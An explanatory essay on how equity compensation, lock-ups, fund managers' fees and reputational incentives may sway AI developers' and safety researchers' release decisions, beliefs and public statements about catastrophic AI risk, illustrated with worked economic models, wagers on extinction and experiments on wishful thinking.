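# Pay that is worthless in a catastrophe, and how it affects judgments of AI risk

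## How AI developers, investors and safety staff are paid

Companies that build advanced AI pay their staff partly in salary and partly in shares, and for many employees the shares are worth far more than the salary. The venture capital firms that invest in these companies also make their money when the share price rises. Yet some of the same people think that AI could cause a catastrophe, in the extreme case human extinction, after which no share would be worth anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its share offering in November 2026 that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" (quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). People in this position decide which models to build and when to release them, and outsiders rely on them for estimates of the risk, so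 it matters whether the form of their pay affects their decisions, beliefs and statements.

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic holds options on 100,000 of the company's shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averages $2.91 for Anthropic's staff, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the closing share price of $119.68 on 3 December 2026, her options are worth about $11.7 million. One estimate in the article is that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each.

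An employee holds $12 million in company shares, and her manager asks whether the next model is safe to release. If she says no, the release slips by some months and the share price may drop. A 10% drop would cost her $1.2 million. If she says yes and is right, she keeps the money. If she says yes and is wrong, and the error is bad enough, she loses her shares and everything else, but people who never owned shares lose everything too.

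Her shares give her a little more to lose if the world ends, which is a reason to prevent a catastrophe. They also make it convenient for her to think a catastrophe unlikely, because on that view the release goes ahead and the shares pay. Both incentives can affect her at once, and evidence that one does is not evidence that the other does.

### Equity and vesting

Equity means shares in a company, or rights to receive them, whose value depends on the company's future. Staff usually get it as options or as restricted stock units, which are promises of a share at a later date. The equity becomes the employee's own over a vesting period, commonly four years, with nothing in the first twelve months and regular instalments after that. Someone who resigns before the period ends normally forfeits the rest, so a researcher who leaves over a safety dispute may lose money by doing so.

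OpenAI's equity pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). This came to 46% of the company's revenue. Google, the nearest earlier case, averaged about $250,000 of equity per employee, adjusted for inflation, around the time it went public. Salaries for many roles at OpenAI start at a little over $200,000. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no shares in the company.

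According to Cameron, Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards before the company went public. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million per person. The equity is unevenly distributed, with some 600 early employees holding more than $100 million each and recent hires holding far less. Each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion.

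### When staff can sell

A vested share in a private company is hard to sell because it has no public market. Companies address this with tender offers, which are share sales they arrange at a set price. Anthropic ran one in February 2026 for current and former employees. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, put its likely size at $5 billion to $6 billion. Anyone who sold had cash nine months before the company went public, but gave up a good deal of profit.

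Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and a private sale to selected investors raised another $26 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The price has swung widely since. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Within five days the price had fallen below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 3 December it had reached $119.68.

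At that last price, the company's roughly 13.4 billion outstanding shares are worth about $1.6 trillion, compared with $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Press figures for the company's value at the first day's close range from $1.27 trillion to $1.76 trillion, and the higher ones apparently include options and other shares that the company has not yet issued. The researcher with 100,000 options gained about $3.8 million on paper between 24 November and 3 December.

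She could not have sold most of her holding. A lock-up is an agreement that bars insiders from selling for a period after a company goes public, mainly to prevent heavy selling from pushing down the share price. The customary period is 180 days, and Anthropic considered a longer one, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. It chose instead to release the shares in stages. On the first trading day, current and former employees and consultants, along with non-founder directors and officers, could sell up to 315 million shares in total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes this limit as 10% of the group's locked-up securities. At the first day's closing price, 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion. If the researcher sold a tenth of her holding at that price, she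 received about $940,000 before tax.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the later dates, drawing on the final prospectus. Another 303 million shares will be released from lock-up on each of 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027, then 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. These later batches cover outside investors as well as staff. A further 1.7 billion shares will be released two trading days after the company reports its annual results, and more after each set of earnings over the next year. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options and other awards would create, so only around a tenth will have been released by early February. Nobody outside the company knows how many staff have sold so far.

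### Fund managers and reputations

Investors in AI companies mostly work through funds, whose managers invest other people's money. The managers' main reward is carried interest, a share of the fund's profits, and they do not bear a matching share of its losses. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, put $435 million into Anthropic, and Cameron values the stake at around $7 billion. If the managers take the conventional fifth of the profit, they will receive about $1.3 billion. If Anthropic had failed, the fund's clients would have lost nearly all of the $435 million, and the managers only what they had put in themselves. Firms with larger stakes have more money depending on the share price. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each hold about $25 billion of Anthropic stock (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

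Career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that raise a person's future pay or influence, is harder to value. It matters most for those who own little equity, such as academics, officials and outside testers. An employee who gives up unvested shares by leaving a company can still keep their reputation and contacts. Steven Adler, for example, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went on to co-found Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). But a reputation for good judgment about AI depends on other people's opinions, and many of those people work at the same few companies.

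### Catastrophe, disaster and pause

Whether such pay rewards caution depends on what happens. A terminal catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, after which no payment, penalty or reputation matters. A survivable disaster is a grave harm after which courts, markets and employers still function and can punish or reward people, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week or an epidemic that began with a model's advice. In a pause, governments or companies stop developing stronger models for a while, existing models stay on sale, and no harm occurs. These three cases affect each form of pay differently.

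| Form of pay | After a terminal catastrophe | After a survivable disaster | After a pause in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares, still unsold | Nothing | Little, if the holder's own company caused it; possibly more than before, if a rival did | Probably less, though a patient holder may recover the loss |
| Unvested equity | Nothing | As for vested shares, and the employer may cancel it or go bankrupt | Probably less, and nothing for staff who lose their jobs before it vests |
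| Cash from a tender offer or market sale | Nothing, apart from what the holder has already enjoyed | Full value, unless a court or the employer recovers it | Full value |
| Carried interest still to come | Nothing | Nothing if the fund's profits disappear, but no bill for its losses | Smaller or later |
| Career capital | Nothing | Ruin for those whom others blame; a gain for those who gave warning | Lower for people who train models, perhaps higher for safety specialists |

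Equity and flat salaries are both worthless after extinction, the first column of outcomes, as a house, a pension or a savings account would be. They differ in the other two columns, where a researcher who holds equity loses money and a salaried colleague does not, if she keeps her job.

Shareholders lose money when their company causes a survivable disaster, so they have a reason to prevent one. But they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a court held Anthropic responsible for $2 trillion of damage, its shares would be close to worthless, and $20 trillion of damage would cost their owners hardly anything extra. Beyond the point of bankruptcy, greater damage adds almost nothing to shareholders' financial losses, even if it includes human extinction. Some employers add a clawback, a rule that lets them cancel or recover pay already awarded. That puts money employees have already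 received at risk, but only if the employer still exists to enforce the rule.

The cost of a pause is easier to foresee. Growth figures in Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, imply that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At a valuation of $1.6 trillion, buyers are paying roughly 24 times a year's revenue at that pace. That price makes sense only if they expect revenue to grow a lot, and a pause would delay the models that are supposed to produce the growth. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will press it to change course. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not give in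 to business pressure. Both statements were predictions, since the company had only just gone public and had no record yet of choosing between its share price and a delay.

Investors may not dislike restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 11.4% around the time that Amodei published a proposal for federal action on AI, though EconoTimes cautions that the timing does not establish a cause. An industry-wide pause might benefit a company that is already ahead. Staff should most expect to lose money when their company delays while its rivals carry on.

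### Money already in hand

The claim that a catastrophe would make AI staff's pay worthless applies only to shares they have not sold. Each of Anthropic's co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to calculations from the final prospectus in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). To receive that money, they needed only that no catastrophe happen by 19 November 2026. It no longer depends on the share price or on the world lasting until 2040, and the same is true of the money staff made by selling shares in February's tender offer.

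This weakens a common reassurance, that founders would never gamble with a technology that could wipe out their own fortunes. A person who expects a catastrophe in ten years can take the job, sell as the lock-up expires and have most of a decade to spend the proceeds. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that changes who benefits, not when the money arrives. Still, $280 million is less than 2% of a stake worth more than $20 billion. The founders and most of their employees remain heavily exposed to the share price. For those employees, the dates that matter over the next year are the lock-up releases, when they can sell shares. Delaying a model could easily lower the price before then, while few people, even among those who fear extinction most, expect it that soon.

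### Choices, beliefs and speech

The researcher's incentives could affect her choice about the release, her belief about its risk, or what she says about that risk. She might begin with an honest estimate of a 5% chance that the model will do grave harm. Her shares might lead her to approve it anyway, still believing that estimate, because the money is worth the gamble to her. Her estimate might instead drift down to 1% as she works through the test results, and she would then approve the release in good conscience. Or she might go on believing 5% but write "low risk" in the report, or write nothing, because candour could hurt the share price or her standing with colleagues.

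In all three cases, outsiders see a researcher with a large stake endorsing the model, but the remedies differ. An anonymous survey would reveal the 5% estimate if she had kept it to herself, but if she had talked herself into believing 1%, the survey would just record that. Paying her in cash from now on would remove her reason to gamble but might not change her belief.

Psychologists call the drift in her estimate motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief partly because holding it is pleasant or profitable. This can happen without lying. For example, she might rerun a test that the model failed, in case the set-up was faulty, but accept a pass without rerunning it. Each step seems reasonable to her, but the errors all push her estimate in the same direction.

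Even a clear gap in opinion between AI staff and everyone else could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins or stays rather than from how being there changes them, so it would not prove that pay had changed anyone's mind. People who think the work is reckless may never apply. Others leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, and later surveys of staff will miss them. Selection can also make staff more worried than the public. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so its staff could be more worried on average even if their shares had made every one of them less worried. To separate the effect of pay from selection, a researcher would need to follow the same people from before they had a stake until after, or assign stakes at random.

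## A worked model of what such pay rewards

A short calculation shows when a stake like the researcher's makes haste worth her while. If AI causes a terminal catastrophe, she ends up with 0. If it does not, she has S, which stands for everything she values about staying alive apart from her shares. If the company also succeeds, her shares bring her a further gain, G. Call the chance of catastrophe p, and the chance that the company succeeds if there is no catastrophe q. A plan is then worth

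(1 − p)(S + qG)

She has two plans. The slow one has a 5% chance of catastrophe and, because a rival may reach the market first, a 40% chance of success. The fast one has a 6% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of success. If she counts only her shares, the slow plan is worth 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38G and the fast plan 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.564G. If she also counts her survival, the slow plan is worth 0.95S + 0.38G and the fast plan 0.94S + 0.564G. Going fast loses her 0.01S and gains her 0.184G, so it is better for her whenever G is more than about 5.4% of S.

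The economist Charles Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. If the researcher values her own survival at that figure, she would prefer the fast plan for any gain above about $543,000. Her shares are worth $12 million, so she would have to value her survival at more than $221 million to prefer the slow plan. If she valued it at $10 million, the fast plan would still be better for her even if its chance of catastrophe were 18%.

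### The case that shares make her careful

Her shares do give her some reason for caution. On the fast plan she expects 60% of $12 million, or $7.2 million, if the world survives. Each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk reduces her expected payout by 1% of that, or $72,000, a loss that a colleague on a flat salary does not face. If both plans had a 60% chance of success, her shares alone would lead her to choose the slow plan, because they would have a 57% chance of paying out, compared with 56.4% on the fast plan. They would also favor the slow plan if the fast plan were dangerous enough, but its chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 37%.

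In some models this restraint is strong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies, each with a stake that a catastrophe at any of them would destroy. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If a lottery decides which company wins the market, regardless of speed, each devotes 0.33% of its computing power to this research, the period lasts 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning, each devotes 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

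The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. So the model is not an estimate of the real danger. It shows that fear of losing their own stakes can be enough to slow companies down a great deal, if slowing down does not make them lose the prize. In the researcher's case, the result depends entirely on the gap between 40% and 60%.

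Her calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the twelfth million dollars is worth as much to her as the first. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists of Jones's earlier work, describes a scale from that work on which a year of life at average American consumption scores about 6 and no amount of money can raise the score to 7. On this scale, an average person can gain at most a sixth of S from any prize, which is still above the 5.4% threshold. But someone who already consumes about 2.8 times the average, or some $155,000 a year, cannot gain as much as 5.4% and should choose the slow plan whatever the shares might pay.

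If that is right, Anthropic's co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each, have no selfish reason to hurry. I would not rely heavily on this, because many people with large fortunes keep working hard to enlarge them. They may want status or influence, or want to give the money away, and the scale doesn't count any of these motives in G.

### Other people's lives

The researcher loses $72,000 of expected share value for each additional percentage point of extinction risk. For everyone else, each point means 80 million expected deaths, or 1% of eight billion people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates in the same way that a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms, because philosophers have argued for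 decades over whether that is sound. That worry hardly applies to a risk as large as one in a hundred.

Caring about other people raises S. Suppose the researcher would give up 10 cents per person to save everyone on Earth. That adds $800 million to S and makes the slow plan better by about $6 million. Anything above three cents per person is enough for her to choose the slow plan, so she needs very little altruism if she applies it consistently to eight billion people.

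AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his own career. To him, a 1% chance of losing that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of his career. Cancelling the project would set his career back by more than that, so he deploys. Grace points out that people rarely send large parts of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it, which suggests that most people give strangers' welfare little weight. The harm may also be decades away, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the benefits.

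Jones asks how much a whole society should spend to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. Across roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, about 21 times Anthropic's market value in early December 2026. If the people at risk could pay the company to choose the slow plan, they could easily offer more than the gain from going fast. No such market exists, so the researcher's calculation leaves out the $100,000 each of them should be willing to pay.

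How much society should really spend depends on what the money can buy. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety spending. The best split satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the extinction risk. V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. Jones's cautious first guesses are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which give 1.8% of GDP. The full model, in which unlimited spending could remove half of a 1% risk, gives 15.8% a year for ten years. Valuing one future generation as large as today's raises that to 29.5%.

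The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Jones ran ten million simulations with different values and found that the best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Danial Lashkari, in a *Discussion* of the paper, questions whether society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. The researcher can't separate them either, because she has no safety budget and can reduce the risk only by going slow, which means giving up the prize.

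### Rivals who would proceed anyway

Suppose now that a rival will release a similar model whatever the researcher's company does. The slow plan might then cut the chance of catastrophe from 6% to only 5.9%, instead of to 5%. The fast plan is then better for her once G exceeds about 0.5% of S, a tenth of the earlier threshold. The table shows the value of each plan to her, in millions of dollars, when G is $12 million.

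| What she counts | Slow plan | Fast plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 4.6 | 6.8 | Fast |
| Shares and her own life, at $10 million | 14.1 | 16.2 | Fast |
| The same, plus 10 cents for each other person | 774.1 | 768.2 | Slow |
| The same, but a rival would proceed anyway | 766.7 | 768.2 | Fast |

So believing that a rival would go ahead can cancel the effect of a lot of altruism. To choose the slow plan in the last row, she would have to value each stranger's life at 28 cents instead of three cents.

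*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of this reasoning, in which two players race to deploy an AI that could give the winner lasting dominance. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. A player who waits faces the same chance of disaster from her rival's AI, so the expected loss from a disaster cancels out when she compares deploying with waiting.

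Suppose development costs 1 unit, a disaster costs 100, and the AI has a 90% chance of being safe. A player with no rival should deploy only if the prize is worth more than 12.2 units. In a race, both players want to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 1.1. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where each player rushes to deploy even though doing so has a negative expected value. Doubling the cost of the disaster widens this region by raising the upper limit to 23.3 while leaving the lower one unchanged.

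The cancellation depends on the rival being ready to deploy at once and with the same risk. If the rival might also hold back, or if waiting leaves time for safety research, the disaster does not cancel, and a worse disaster is a stronger reason to wait. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable when the expected harm outweighs the advantage of being first. I think most of the disagreement about racing is about which of these descriptions fits the AI industry, a question that algebra cannot settle.

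Tan also considers a player who believes her own AI is safer than her rival's. This belief gives her a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. In the researcher's model, this means the slow plan carries the higher chance of catastrophe, because it lets a less careful company win. The more she cares about other people, the more she then favours the fast plan. Häggström notes that this kind of distrust lay behind the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of these companies may be right to think its AI is safer, but they can hardly all be right, and the belief is convenient for anyone who owns the company's shares.

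The answer is less absolute in Gan's model. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and hopes to take the prize from the other two. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as a jointly run industry would require. A rule that bound all three and aimed only at their joint profit would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less.

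### Limited liability

In a survivable disaster, a researcher who is not among the victims loses her shares, but S is unchanged. She stands to lose less than in an extinction, though the harm to others may still be vast. Limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, also affects which precautions a company will pay for.

Suppose a company worth $1.6 trillion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society, twice its cost. The owners can lose at most $1.6 trillion, so it is worth only $1.6 billion to them, and they have a financial reason to refuse it. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay for all the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that lead companies to take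 too little care, along with the hope of a government rescue. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but the point about judgment-proof companies is standard economics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that companies may invest too little in safety when the harm falls on third parties.

In the extreme case, extinction, no court is left to award damages. Tan argues that liability can still deter it, because a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure will be survivable. A company that takes care to avoid a ruinous lawsuit also makes extinction less likely, if both would begin with the same kind of fault. This seems right, but it works less well for a danger that arises only in far more capable systems, which precautions against ordinary lawsuits might not address.

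### Fund managers and rare large losses

Investment fund managers are a well-studied case of people who profit from risks that seldom materialise. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) invent a manager called Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million of other people's money. He charges 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above what government bonds earn.

Oz has no talent for investing. He sells 111 contracts, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He gets $100,000 for each contract. He puts this money and his clients' $100 million, about $111 million in all, into government bonds that pay 4%. If the event does not happen, his clients see a return of 15.5%. If it does, he has to pay out $111 million, and they are left with about $4.5 million. On average, before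 fees, they earn little more than the bonds alone would have paid them. Over five years, Oz can expect more than $19 million in fees, and there is a 59% chance that the fund closes without a crash and nobody ever finds out.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one under any fee contract that never makes the manager pay for losses. Someone with no skill who imitates a manager beating the market by 10% a year for five years has a 62% chance of getting through all five. A 2008 version by Young and Foster adds that making managers invest in their own funds does not fully solve the problem. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) finds that deferral and clawback do not fully solve it either unless clients can also see what the manager is holding. No pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on their past returns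 alone.

The same difficulty applies to an AI company's safety record. A company has an 82% chance of completing ten releases without a catastrophe if each carries a 2% risk, and a 99% chance if each carries a 0.1% risk. Ten safe releases are therefore weak evidence of which risk the company was taking, and if the catastrophe is terminal, nobody will ever look back on a bad record. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that if companies applied that limit to each release separately, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

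Oz survives the crash and keeps his fees, but the researcher would die in an extinction, and no fee can make up for that. The comparison fits better for survivable disasters, and for anyone who has already sold shares, as many bankers had before 2008.

### Forecasts that only survivors can check

A terminal catastrophe also distorts the incentives of people who depend on their reputations rather than on shares. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of catastrophe is p and publishes a forecast r. A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. If the catastrophe happens, the penalty is (1 − r)², and if it does not, the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

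p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

As r rises, this changes at a rate of 2(r − p), which is zero when r = p. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing what she believes.

After an extinction, however, nobody is left to impose the penalty (1 − r)². The only part that can ever affect her is

(1 − p)r²

which is lowest at r = 0, whatever p is. Say she believes 10%. If both outcomes counted, she would expect a penalty of 0.09 for publishing 10% and 0.10 for publishing zero, so honesty would pay. When only survivors keep score, she expects 0.009 for publishing 10% and nothing for publishing zero.

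Such pay can shape a profession even if every member is honest. As long as no catastrophe happens, the people who forecast zero risk have the best track record. Employers and editors who go by track records will then favour them, even if the true risk was 10% a year and everyone was lucky.

Reputations also depend on what an audience likes to hear now, and some audiences reward alarm. Suppose the forecaster gets an immediate benefit of 0.1 × r because her colleagues admire people who take the danger seriously. Her best forecast becomes 0.05 / (1 − p). She would publish 5.1% if she believed 1%, and 6.3% if she believed 20%, so readers would learn very little about her beliefs from the forecast, which would mainly reflect her colleagues' preferences. In a company that dislikes alarming forecasts, the same effect would push her forecast towards zero. Forecasts of survivable disasters don't have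 this problem, because people will be around to check them.

### Bets on extinction

Economists often suggest bets as a test of whether people mean what they say. An ordinary bet on extinction fails because the pessimist has to pay if she is wrong but won't be alive to collect if she is right.

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. A post on the economics site Econlib (2012) called such a contract an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist receives the premium at once and pays out only if the disaster does not happen. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still walking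 on its surface.

Yudkowsky gains from the bet only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50%, assuming a dollar today is worth the same to him as a dollar in 2030. But the bet also works as a loan. Caplan (2017) describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 and nothing if humanity were extinct, which is better than the bet however likely extinction is. Yudkowsky warned against reading much into the bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he proposed this one partly as a joke, to put Caplan's luck on the side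 of human survival.

A larger bet depended on trust. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports, and described the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, which is equivalent to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Grilo thought extinction so unlikely that his main worry was whether Colbourn would pay, and he calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60% of the money. Colbourn could have pledged his house, but had heard that a court might not enforce the contract. Setting aside cash as security would have defeated the purpose, because a pessimist gains from such a bet only if she can spend the money before extinction.

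Colbourn said he could not get a bank loan because he had no steady income, and that he bet mainly to show he was serious. So the rate he accepted reflects his access to credit and his wish for publicity as well as his fear of AI. He has since bet with Caplan on even steeper terms than Yudkowsky's, taking $250 in 2026 in exchange for $500 in 2030.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, argues that people who really expected extinction would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has much less force against more moderate fears. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction within four years should treat a 5% loan as costing about 2.3% a year, which is attractive but no reason to mortgage everything. She may also prefer to keep her savings for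 the 90% chance that she will need them.

Bets work better when both sides will be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, anyone betting purely for profit should join MacAskill's side if they put the chance of such growth above 20% and Moll's if they put it below, a clean dividing line that no bet on extinction gives.

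Employees who accept shares in place of salary are in much the same position as Caplan, because they give up money now and get more later if the world survives. An employee who expects a catastrophe should prefer cash and sell any shares early. But anyone who does not want all their savings in one company should do the same, so early sales by AI staff are weak evidence of what they believe about extinction.

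### What share prices can reveal

Ignoring interest, investors should be willing to pay about (1 − p)qG for a stake that pays G if the company succeeds. A government bond that pays B if the world survives is worth (1 − p)B. The ratio of the two values is qG/B, which doesn't depend on p. Extinction would wipe out bonds, houses and gold along with AI shares, so fearing it gives investors no reason to move money from one to another. The price of AI shares relative to other assets depends on how likely investors think success is, given that everyone survives.

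No one can work out p from the share price alone, either. A 6% chance of catastrophe with a 60% chance of success gives a price of 0.564 of G, and so does a 29.5% chance of catastrophe with an 80% chance of success. If the researcher's company switched from the slow plan to the fast one, its share price should rise by 48%, even if every investor knew that the switch made extinction more likely. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after reading in its prospectus that AI might pose existential risks. They may have thought the warning was exaggerated, but they could also have believed it and paid the same price.

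A trader who is sure that the market underestimates the danger from AI cannot easily correct the market. She could bet on a fall in AI shares, but if extinction proves her right, nobody will be left to pay her. She profits only if other investors become alarmed while the markets are still open. Share prices can reflect fear of a panic, a lawsuit, a survivable disaster or a government pause, because shareholders would live to bear those losses.

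Interest rates are a somewhat better guide. People who see a 1% chance of extinction each year have less reason to save, and should want roughly one percentage point more interest to lend. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that this impatience remains even if people care about their descendants, since their descendants would not survive either. The impatience also makes long-term investments less attractive, including those in preventing extinction. But interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they then have less need to save, so a rise alone would not show which outcome they expect. Low rates would be some evidence that savers expect neither, or that they have not acted on what they expect.

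## Experiments on whether a stake changes belief

The researcher in the worked example knew the odds of each plan and only had to choose. Real safety staff have to estimate the odds, and a stake could sway their estimates. Experiments can test this without selection effects by randomly assigning which outcome each participant gains from.

### Why a hopeful belief might pay

The economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to good things. A hopeful belief therefore brings satisfaction before anything has happened. The cost comes later, when the person makes worse decisions because of it. In the simplest version of the model, a person spends one period waiting for a payoff and receives it in the next. Leaving aside a discount for delay, her well-being is

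W = ½Ê[u] + ½E[u]

where u is the satisfaction she gets from the payoff. Ê[u] is the average she expects, given what she believes, and E[u] is the average she will really get. Hopeful beliefs raise the first term. They lower the second only if they make her act differently. If she has no decision to make, her best belief is that everything will turn out well. Nobody sits down and picks beliefs in this way, but the model assumes that the mind behaves as if it did.

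When there is a decision to make, small errors are still cheap. Someone whose estimate is slightly off makes mostly the same choices as before, and the few that change were close calls anyway. Suppose the researcher's honest estimate is a 5% chance of grave harm. Each percentage point she takes off it is worth $1,000 to her in peace of mind, and being wrong by n points costs her $125 × n² through bad decisions. The first point brings her $1,000 and costs $125. The fourth adds $875 to the cost, which is still worth paying, but the fifth would add $1,125. She ends up believing 1%. In general, the number of points she takes off is

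h / 2c

where h is the value of each point to her and c is the cost of being wrong by one point. If errors cost four times as much, she would take off only one point and believe 4%. If c fell from $125 to $100, she would believe there was no risk at all.

The model includes only the harm an error does to the person who makes it. Suppose the researcher's over-optimistic report leads the company to release an AI system that adds one percentage point of extinction risk. If she values her life at $10 million, her expected loss is $100,000, which ought to keep her realistic. But if her report has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the company's decision, her expected loss is $100, which gives her little reason to be realistic unless she also gives weight to other people's losses. So the model predicts the most optimism among people who have a lot to hope for and little influence.

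Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, sets this model against a rival in which a stake simply tilts people's beliefs, whatever the tilt costs them. In the rival model,

q ∝ p × e^(ψf)

where p is the probability a person would give to an outcome if she had no stake, q is the one she gives, f is her payoff from that outcome, and ψ measures how optimistic she is. If the researcher's stake divides the odds of harm by five, her 5% becomes about 1%, and making errors more expensive does not change it. If Brunnermeier and Parker are right, paying people for accuracy should make them more realistic. If the rival model is right, only a smaller stake or better evidence will help.

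### Taking a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment in this field. Pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each student said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a reward for a good guess. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

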